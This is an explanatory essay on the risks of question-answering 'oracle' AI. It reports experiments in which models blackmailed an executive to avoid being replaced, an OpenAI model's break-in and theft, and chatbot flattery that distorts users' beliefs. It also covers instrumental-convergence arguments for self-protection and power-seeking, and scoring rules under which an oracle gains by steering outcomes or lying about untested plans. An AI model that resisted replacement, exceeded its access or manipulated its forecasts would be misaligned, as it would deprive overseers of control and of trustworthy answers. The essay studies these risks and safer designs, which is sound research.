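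The AI's advice made no clear difference to how much people gave. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. Gaps of that size could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

The AI in this study was told to advise, while the models in the persuasion trials were told to win. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It seems to have adjusted its advice to the person it was talking to. Flattery of this kind probably won't lead people to new views, but it may make them more certain of the ones they already hold.

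Even deliberate persuasion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their contest with the debaters and canvassers again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers had also paid the participants, who spent about 14 minutes in the original conversations. Few voters would spend that long arguing with a machine about housing policy unpaid.

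All this makes it less likely that a chatbot could persuade a whole country in an afternoon. It is less reassuring about an oracle that advises a government, because officials would consult it every day and pay close attention, and it would need to convince only a few of them. It also matters little if an opinion fades after the person has acted on it. The organisers of a petition keep the signatures of people who later lose interest, and a city that has built the wrong flood barrier still has it after its officials change their minds.

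The trials also used current models and topics on which most adults already have opinions. A superintelligence might persuade far better, but there may be a limit to how far anyone can change a person's mind in a conversation, and nobody has measured where that limit is.

### Losing the ability to judge

People can ignore a bad answer only if they can recognise one. Imagine a city whose engineers ask an oracle to check the design of every bridge. The oracle is right for twenty years, and the younger engineers never learn to do the calculations themselves. Then it makes a mistake, and nobody notices. The oracle didn't deceive anyone, and the engineers' trust in it was reasonable.

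*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports signs of this over much shorter periods. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved results on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. Once the help was removed, the people who had used it did significantly worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Liu suggests that using the AI had led them to expect immediate answers.

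The effect of AI help on learning may depend on how people use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people learning to solve logic puzzles, cites earlier work in which AI help benefited learners when it supported their understanding and didn't let them skip the task. The new study examines whether people keep working on the puzzles themselves while help is available.

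Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars now, but satellite navigation gets them home. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Who's in Charge?* to distinguish lost skills from what they call disempowerment. By their definition, an AI disempowers a person to the extent that it leaves them with false beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values.

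Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with the company's model Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude read and classify the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

In some conversations, Claude told people they were right about elaborate plots against them. In others, people asked it fifty or a hundred times what to write to a romantic partner, and appeared to send its words more or less unchanged. A few came back with regrets, and one recurring remark was "it wasn't me".

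Severe cases were rare. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had serious potential to distort somebody's view of reality. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were much riskier than average. About 8% of them had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. These figures mostly describe what could have happened, because the researchers saw only the chat. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that somebody had actually adopted a distorted belief. They consider this a minimum, since people who have been misled don't always find out or return to complain.

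Sharma and colleagues calculate that, even at a low rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. People seem to like some of the answers that are worst for them, much as Cheng and colleagues found with flattery, so customer ratings would be a poor way to find out whether an oracle was doing harm.

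### Safer questions

Armstrong and colleagues recommend asking only narrow, technical questions with clearly defined terms. People should be able to test the answer without relying on the oracle, and to undo the results if something goes wrong. A design for a better battery is a fairly good example, because engineers can build it, measure how much charge it holds and abandon the design if the battery catches fire. A mathematical proof written in Lean is better, since other programs can check every line even if no human fully understands it.

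CFCs show why being able to undo the results matters as much as testing. Midgley's question was very narrow and technical, and his answer passed its tests. If only a few hundred refrigerators had used the gas for the first fifty years, the ozone layer would have been fine. But companies rarely want to wait fifty years, and waiting would be even harder if rivals could use the same oracle.

The rules also exclude many of the questions people would most like to ask, and few people would build a superintelligence and then ask it only narrow questions, such as ones about batteries. "How can we make the world better?" is extremely broad, and the answer could easily be a plan that achieves some definition of "better" while sacrificing everything the definition left out.

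Armstrong and colleagues advise against asking an oracle "Is there at least one god?", even though the answer would give nobody a weapon. People don't agree on what would count as a god, or even on what it would mean for one to exist, so a bare yes or no would be worthless. The oracle would have to explain the concepts first, and because it would understand them far better than its listeners, they would have to take its explanation on trust. They could end up letting it change their most basic ideas about the world, with no way to test whether it was misleading them. Dwar Reyn asks Brown's machine almost exactly this question before anyone has tested the machine on something they could check, and it answers yes without explaining.

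## Does a machine that answers questions need goals of its own?

An oracle with goals would have a reason to choose answers that lead people to act in ways that serve those goals. Some researchers think a very capable machine could work without any goals, while others think it would end up with them whatever its builders intended.

### A map that doesn't drive

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit working on how to make superintelligence safe. One part of it, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, suggests that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. Drivers can ask for a different route or ignore the map. The program isn't trying to maximise anything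 by getting them to obey, so it has no reason to trick them.

Karnofsky called such a program a tool. He thought tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given their data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring options. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always choose the tool version, because almost all existing software could already run that way. For example, IBM's quiz program Watson could list its best guesses with a score for each.

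A tool is an oracle by this definition, but Karnofsky complained that Armstrong and colleagues had written as if every oracle were an agent trapped in a box. He also answered three objections:

- A program that kept improving its own code might turn into an agent. Karnofsky replied that people could end the process after a set number of rounds and keep the improved tool.
- A tool might do something dangerous to get more data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and report what else would be worth collecting.
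- People racing for power might build agents anyway. He accepted that they might, but thought the remedy was security against reckless people, who would be unlikely to use anybody's theory of safe goals.

Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied that Google Maps is a misleading example because its plans are so easy to explain. A driver can see whether a route leads to the right town. If a machine recommends a strand of DNA that makes a cancer-curing protein, biologists may not even be able to check that the protein will fold into the right shape. The full reasoning might involve billions of steps, so the machine has to choose what to tell them. To choose well, it needs to predict what they will understand and do.

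The machine's choice of answer can go badly wrong. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine predicts that if it tells him he will soon die, he will kill himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. So it tells him that, and the forecast comes true. A programmer could rule out this answer by scoring the machine on how good people think the outcome is, but the machine might then score higher by lying to them.

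Yudkowsky's reply shows that a useful planner has to model the people who read its plans. It doesn't show that the planner must have goals, since a program can predict how people will react to an answer without choosing the answer because of that reaction. But somebody has to decide how the machine picks a few facts out of millions, and an obvious method is to score its selections by how readers respond.

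*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could lead to an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan using only the resources they already have. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be far more capable than anything else they own. The best plan could therefore be to let the tool act on its own.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would also be less intelligent than agents, because much of thinking well is choosing what to compute, what to learn from and what to try. For example, a medical trial that checks its results as they come in often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would. Branwen adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has learned when to hold back.

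Branwen is probably right about performance, but most of the choices he lists are narrow. A program that picks which example to study next is choosing an action, but it needn't have any preference about the world outside its training. Early large language models became very capable by learning to predict a fixed collection of text. Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward.

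### Why almost any goal could lead to self-protection

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a chess robot could have a reason to fight its owner even if nobody deliberately gave it one. A robot that cares only about chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once somebody turns it off. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that it would try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

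Staying on and gaining resources are instrumental goals, things that a system seeks because they help with almost any other aim. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a more careful version of the argument. It depends on the following premises, the last of which is easy to overlook:

1. The system has a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and it chooses the actions that it expects to achieve that goal best.
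2. The goal depends on what happens in the future.
3. The system is more likely to achieve the goal if it stays on, keeps the same goal and gains resources.
4. It is intelligent enough to work this out and has some way to act on it.
5. It doesn't care enough about anything else to hold back.

If all five are true, the system will probably try to protect itself and gain resources, whatever its final goal is. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would always help it, and people might get in its way. Giving the machine a modest goal may not prevent this. A machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep collecting resources to check its count, if doing so didn't conflict with its goals.

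Bostrom added several qualifications. A system without the technology to use extra resources may have little reason to collect them, and rivals of similar power could change what it decides to do. Software that can copy itself might not try to prevent the loss of one copy, as long as another carried on with the same goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects mainly to the fifth premise. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, power might be useful to most machines even if most don't seek it, and a machine could seek some power without being willing to disempower humanity to get more.

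Thorstad's objection shows that the argument is incomplete, but his example works because he is a person with ordinary scruples. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a clever machine would have scruples too. Whether it did would depend on how people built and trained it.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

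Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered agents in worlds with a finite number of states, where a reward function gives each state a number and the agent always acts to get the most reward.

Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in a library or in a garden. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six different orders. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of those orders, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. If there are 1,000 final states and only one is "off", being off is best in one of every 1,000 orders.

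The general proof compares two sets of options, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled. Whenever a reward function makes the smaller set better, swapping the rewards between that set and its copy makes the larger set better. The smaller set can therefore be best for at most half of the arrangements of the rewards. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

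They also define power as roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the "off" state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

The theorem assumes agents that maximise reward perfectly, which Turner and colleagues note even superhuman systems rarely do in complicated environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected value of the outcomes. But the theorem still counts every arrangement of rewards equally, while developers choose rewards deliberately, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.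 They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the agents in the theorem would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

Thorstad shows how much this argument depends on counting states. In his example, the agent, instead of switching off, could enter a place called Dreamland and stay there for ever, doing harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 2,000 states and there were 999 final states elsewhere, Dreamland would contain the best state in about two thirds of the orders. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go there and leave people alone. If a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what a real agent would do, which also weakens the original argument about the "off" state.

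In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power helps with most goals, but shows that the idea often predicts very little. Many choices can't be ranked by how much power they give unless we know what the agent wants. For example, whether a seat in parliament or a large fortune gives more power depends on the agent's goals. The idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, so it may be a poor guide to today's systems but a better one to a superintelligence.

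### When the argument applies to an oracle

All of this is about agents. Karnofsky noticed that Omohundro's paper defines an AI as something with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, which assumes what he was questioning. An oracle's only actions are its answers, so the argument applies to it only if it chooses them for their effects.

Suppose the owners of two oracles ask each one whether to buy it more computers. The first oracle gives whatever answer it estimates is most likely to be true, which is that more computers would help slightly. The second gives whatever answer will maximize the number of questions it answers correctly over the next ten years. It exaggerates the benefits, because more computers would let it answer more questions correctly. Only the second oracle has a reason to mislead its owners or to avoid being switched off, even though people might describe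 both as "trying to be accurate" and the two might agree on every question about chemistry.

Yudkowsky once argued informally that every oracle would be like an agent. Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* summarises his reasoning as follows. An intelligent machine must select a few correct beliefs from a huge number of possible ones, so it has the goal of holding correct beliefs, and more computing power would help it achieve that goal. In the extreme case, it might turn everything outside its box into computers. This argument is too quick, because a machine can search very hard for the right answer with the computers it has without having any preference about how many it will have tomorrow.

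Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a related objection to Omohundro. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the positions and moves that it searches, and those moves don't include stopping somebody from unplugging it. This is a good reason not to worry about ordinary chess programs, but it is less reassuring about an oracle that makes plans for a government, because the oracle's search would have to cover people, computers and quite possibly itself.

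### How a trained system might acquire goals

The builders of an oracle would want the first kind, but they can't simply write that into a modern AI system. They train the system, and training can produce behaviour nobody specified. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the system might acquire goals.

A machine that answers questions could come to act as if it had goals through imitation. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by or about people who want something, such as to sell a car, win an argument or stay alive. To predict what a hostage will say next, it helps to model somebody who is desperate to survive. Predicting a person's aims doesn't mean sharing them, and a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. But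 if a model continues a story in the murderer's voice and a computer carries out its words as commands, it may not matter much whether the model really has the murderer's aims. Branwen thought the danger of tools containing agents was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate an agent.

The other is reward. After the first stage, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The model is therefore shaped by how its answers affect the raters, and one familiar result is flattery. Bengio and colleagues argue that this favours answers that steer people over answers that inform them. They propose training that never rewards a system for the effects of its answers.

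Rewarding approval might produce only a habit of flattery, or it might produce a system that aims at approval. The two could look the same throughout training. They would behave differently if the system discovered a new way to get high ratings, such as editing the file that records them. A system with only the habit would keep flattering people, while one that aimed at approval might edit the file.

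Simple systems have learned the wrong aim. Thorstad describes one that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to collect keys as an end in itself, and when there were plenty of keys it ignored the chests. He doubts that a language model with a broad knowledge of human affairs would make such mistakes, let alone catastrophic ones. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

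That exchange shows that the model understands why the plan is wrong, which the key collector could never do. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do, because both people and machines can explain why something is wrong and then do it.

### Testing for goals

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at an invented firm. In one scenario, they told the model that its goal was to promote American competitiveness. The model then read emails revealing that an executive would replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but still did it.

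For some models, either the threat of replacement or a conflict between their goal and the firm's plans was enough to cause harmful behaviour. When the researchers removed both, the blackmail stopped. This suggests the models were responding to the threat or the conflict, rather than just using any secret they came across.

The obvious objection is that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had closed off most of the harmless options and put the affair right next to the threat. They admitted that this might have prompted the models to use every detail they had been given. The models might have treated the scenario as a story to continue. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute made a broader complaint in 2025, comparing work on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls.

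Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. So an obviously artificial scenario might make a model look safer than it is. But the model's stated conclusion may not have determined its behaviour, and playing a character could still explain both figures.

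In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers measured how well models could do the separate parts of a task, such as estimating the heights of blocks and stacking them. From this they worked out how well each model should do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities. Most models pursued the goal but did worse than this, and encouraging them made only a moderate difference.

People supplied the goal in both experiments, so neither shows a machine inventing its own. People also supplied the goal in the OpenAI model's break-in of July 2026, though that case is harder to dismiss as contrived because the model stole from a real company. An assigned goal might be enough to make an oracle dangerous, and "answer as many questions correctly as possible" is such a goal.

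### Few developers are building oracles

Even if a tool without goals is possible, there may be little demand for it. Branwen points out that people want the profit from a trade, rather than excellent advice about which share to buy for the next few microseconds. If a person's approval takes half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. The person may also become less useful as the program improves. Branwen writes that by around 2007, human errors such as clicking on the wrong square were increasingly deciding games in chess tournaments for teams that combined people and computers.

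Much ordinary software already acts without asking, and one of Yudkowsky's examples was the car, which adjusts its fuel mixture without checking with the driver. Tarsney thinks it far from obvious that a highly capable AI has to be an agent, but expects people to build agents anyway, because a system that can carry out a complicated plan can replace paid work. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website for a 2025 book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that AI systems tend to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective.

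By late 2026, the leading AI products could browse the web, send email and make purchases through their users' accounts. The same models can still list options and leave the decision to a person, as Karnofsky proposed, but few developers are building systems that can only do that. Anyone who built a pure oracle could turn it into an agent with a short program that prompts it for the next action and then carries that action out.

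## What happens when an answer changes the thing it predicts?

Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle whether a local bank will fail this week, and prints the answer. If the answer is yes, the many readers with savings there may rush to withdraw their money and bring the bank down. A prediction like this is performative, meaning that people's reactions to it change the chance of the event it predicts. Performative predictions give an oracle a way to affect the world even if its only goal is accuracy. If it is rewarded for being right, it can earn that reward by causing an outcome as well as by foreseeing one.

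### Can a public forecast come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem made economic forecasting impossible. In a 1928 thesis, he argued that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so undermine itself (described in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*). He believed the same of all predictions about society, though not of predictions about nature.

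Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he illustrated it with an invented bank run and applied it mainly to racial discrimination. A forecast can also cause its own failure. When a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up.

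*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic, as did Herbert Simon in the same year. A forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a self-consistent answer, one that is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it.

Imagine a radio station that forecasts how many cars will cross a bridge. If it forecast none, 8,000 drivers would cross, and for every ten cars it adds to the forecast, six drivers stay away. If it forecasts 8,000 cars, only 3,200 cross, and if it forecasts 3,200, 6,080 cross. But if it forecasts 5,000, 3,000 drivers stay away and 5,000 cross, so the forecast is correct.

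Simon's proof that such an answer exists can be drawn in a square. Distance along the bottom edge is the forecast, from 0% to 100%, and height is the result after people have heard it. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A line showing the result for each forecast must start on the left edge, where every point is on or above the diagonal, and end on the right edge, where every point is on or below it. If the line has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

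The proof fails if people's reaction jumps, because the line then has a gap. Suppose a festival has a 20% risk of a deadly crush, and the city will cancel it if the forecast risk is 10% or more. If the forecast is at least 10%, the city cancels and the risk falls to zero. If the forecast is lower, the festival goes ahead and the risk is 20%. No forecast can be right once the city has read it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that the same problem can arise in a model of a whole economy, where a correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

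### When a false answer gets the best score

Machine learning researchers long treated predictions as having no effect on what they predicted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

When a model's predictions stop fitting the facts, developers usually retrain it on newer data. The radio station could similarly use each day's count as the next day's forecast. Starting from 8,000, it would forecast 3,200, then 6,080, then 4,352, and gradually settle at 5,000. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in this way if people react weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain technical conditions. Otherwise it may never settle. If every ten extra cars in the forecast deterred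 twelve drivers, the counts would swing further from the self-consistent answer each day.

A self-consistent answer doesn't always get the best score, as another of their examples shows. To illustrate with specific numbers, suppose a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads if the forecast is 50%, and every ten points added to the forecast raise that chance by two points. The self-consistent forecast is then 75%. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the penalty is the square of the forecast's error, the honest forecast of 75% has an average penalty of 0.188. A forecast of 83% raises the real chance only to about 77%, but its average penalty is 0.183. The exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate, but it also makes the coin more predictable, and the second effect on the penalty is slightly larger.

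A predictor can score well in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting its predictions to the world as it is, and steering means pushing the world towards a state that is easier to predict.

Self-consistency doesn't guarantee a good score either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that there are efficient ways to find self-consistent predictors, but that such a predictor can have the largest possible expected error. For example, a forecast of 50% might make an event happen half the time, when a higher forecast would have made it almost certain.

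The squared penalty is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. But that guarantee assumes the forecast has no effect on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made this assumption explicit in 1956.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues asked in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) whether some other scoring rule would restore honesty. They proved that for every strictly proper rule, there is a case where exactly one answer is self-consistent but a different answer scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent.

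Their example is a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run. If it announces a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the AI forecasts a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run on the bank, the actual chance will match the forecast. An honest forecast of p has an expected squared penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the chance of one rises to 94.6%, and the expected penalty is only 0.054, lower than for any other forecast. An AI that minimised its expected penalty would therefore tell readers that a run was certain, even if it had no wish to harm the bank and could have told them truthfully that the risk was 10%.

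The errors are smaller if the oracle has little influence. Suppose a yes-or-no forecast is scored by squared error, and adding ten percentage points to it can't move the real chance by more than two. The best-scoring forecast is then wrong by at most ten points. Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers.

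They found a partial remedy for questions with two outcomes. If people know a limit on the oracle's influence, they can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring answer as close to the truth as they like. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. A human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, and a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives simple rules that remove the incentive to manipulate, but only within its model of yes-or-no predictions.

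Asking about plans causes a related problem, which Oesterheld and colleagues trace to earlier work on decision markets. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 5% chance, and a company will adopt whichever plan the oracle rates higher. If the oracle is honest, the company picks A, and the oracle's expected penalty, the squared error of its forecast, is 0.24. If the oracle instead gives A a 1% chance, the company picks B, and the expected penalty is less than 0.05. The lie goes undetected because the company never tries plan A. One proposed solution is for the company to occasionally choose a plan at random, so that any forecast might be tested.

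Training also affects which answer an oracle gives. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions, repeated retraining leads to self-consistent answers, because each round adjusts the forecast to fit the latest outcomes and doesn't reward the oracle for changing them. Which self-consistent answer it reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank example, a first forecast slightly below 60% would drift down to 10%, and one slightly above would drift up to 90%. The bank's survival could therefore depend on an accident of training, but this is still better than having an oracle that seeks out the answer with the best score.

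The mathematics above shows which answers score best. It isn't evidence that today's models steer the world in this way, and training a model only on a fixed collection of old text would do little to encourage such steering. The incentive appears when developers reward a system for predictions that people have already read and acted on.

### An oracle that is rewarded only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. They deliberately assumed the worst, which was that the oracle could be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would trick people into setting it free. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

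1. People ask about something measurable, F, such as a company's profit in three months. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. Occasionally, with a small probability, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what F turns out to be and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

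The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule, such as minus the squared error.

A manipulative answer gains the oracle nothing, because the reward is zero whenever anyone can read the answer. When the reward isn't zero, nobody reads the answer, so F can't depend on it. The usual guarantee for proper scoring rules then applies again, and the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that an erasure has happened. This is true even if erasures are rare. If they happen once in a thousand questions, every answer's expected reward is divided by a thousand, so the same answer still has the highest expected reward.

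Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with companies whose profits rise when the oracle predicts high profits. Each company's actual profit is 0.7 times what it would have made undisturbed, plus 0.6 times the published prediction. If a company would have made 6 undisturbed, the counterfactual oracle answers 6. People read this and act on it, and the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A self-consistent answer x must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5. An oracle rewarded for matching the profit made after publication would answer 10.5, and the company would make exactly that, 75% more than it would have made undisturbed.

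They also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 such companies, which would range from 0 to 25 if no prediction were published. The network learned only from cases where its prediction was erased instead of published. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not, because actual profits were 30% higher than predicted. An investor could still have used the published predictions to pick the most profitable company.

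The counterfactual oracle is most useful when people want a warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that when we ask about future dangers, we want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. Asked about the festival, a counterfactual oracle would answer 20%, since that is the risk if nobody reads the answer. The city would then cancel the festival, and the forecast would have been useful even though it didn't come true.

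The design requires somebody to find out the truth even after an answer is erased. If doctors ask whether a drug works, the answer is useful only if they would still test the drug after an erasure. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which they had read the second one's answer. A government facing an epidemic would have to accept that it might occasionally lose an answer it badly needed, and many governments would probably cheat.

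Holtman avoids erasing real answers by moving the erasures into the oracle's own model of the world, in which people always see a blank screen. But the oracle then has to predict a situation that never occurs in its records. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question.

The argument for safety also depends on the oracle pursuing only this reward and being unable to tamper with the automatic judge. If training gave the oracle a different aim, it could still pursue that aim through the answers people read.

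Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The oracle picks from a short list of answers its makers believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies. Its reward depends only on the current question, so it gains nothing by spreading a harmful message over several answers. Using two oracles at once could undo this protection. If the makers trust any message of up to 5 bits, they might ask each oracle for half of a 10-bit answer, and the halves could form any of 1,024 messages that nobody has checked.

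This design doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. If an oracle names the share that will rise most, investors may buy it and make it rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

### Three answers that would all come true

A founder wants to know how likely her startup is to succeed. A counterfactual oracle would tell her how likely success is if nobody reads the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that she and her investors are about to read it, so the answer doesn't describe their actual situation. People consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them, and Heitzig doesn't think designers should try to prevent that.

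In Heitzig's example, a confident forecast brings in money and makes everyone work harder, while a bleak one does the opposite. If the oracle announces that the chance of success is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the announcement makes that forecast correct. If the oracle says nothing, the chance is 0.4, so a counterfactual oracle would presumably answer 0.4. By Heitzig's formula, reading that answer lowers the chance to 0.31. If the oracle corrected its answer to 0.31, the chance would fall to 0.23, and further corrections would take it down to 0.1. The answer 0.8 is unstable, because repeated corrections would take a slightly lower forecast down to 0.1 and a slightly higher one up to 0.9.

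An oracle that has to give one self-consistent number must therefore choose among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Its expected squared penalty, p(1 − p), is 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. An oracle that only minimizes this penalty would reject 0.8, but it would have no reason to prefer 0.9, which means the startup will probably succeed, to 0.1, which means it will probably fail. There would still be a tie if the oracle could give numbers that aren't self-consistent. Announcing 0 leads to a 5% chance of success and announcing 1 leads to a 95% chance, so both have an expected penalty of 0.05.

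Something other than accuracy has to determine which forecast the machine gives, and that factor will largely decide what happens to the company. It might be a harmless quirk of training. But Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this freedom to bring about outcomes that suit it, without ever giving a wrong answer. Auditors who only compared its forecasts with the results would not detect this.

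### Answering with a set of numbers

Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule. A reader might act on the whole set or settle on some part of it, and each of these readings would lead to some actual chance of success. The set must contain exactly the chances that can arise in this way. If f(C′) is the chance that results when people act on C′, then the set C must satisfy

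C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The parts of C include the empty set, which stands for getting no answer at all.

Several sets may meet this condition. A theorem by the mathematicians Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others, and the oracle has to report that one. The festival is a simple case:

1. If the city gets no forecast, the festival goes ahead and the risk is 20%, so the set must contain 20%.
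2. If the city reads "20%", it cancels and the risk is zero, so the set must also contain 0%.
3. If the city reads "0%", the festival goes ahead and the risk is 20%, which is already in the set.
4. If the city reads both numbers, it either cancels or goes ahead, and the risk is again 0% or 20%.

Nothing new can turn up after that, so the answer is "0% or 20%". This pair is right for the festival, although no single number was. The oracle had no choices to make at any step, because the designers had fixed the rule in advance and the city's reactions determined the rest. If an answer has no effect on the event, the set shrinks to one ordinary probability. In harder cases the search may never finish, but Heitzig shows that rounding the answers makes it stop after a limited number of steps.

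The rule removes the oracle's choice among answers, but it relies on estimates of how people would react to answers they never receive. Only the estimate for the answer the oracle gives can be tested, so mistakes or bias in the others could go unnoticed. Heitzig leaves this problem open. He would have one program estimate the reactions and a separate one search for the set, so that the first could be trained for accuracy alone. He suggests adding the rule to Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a predictor with no stake in the results.

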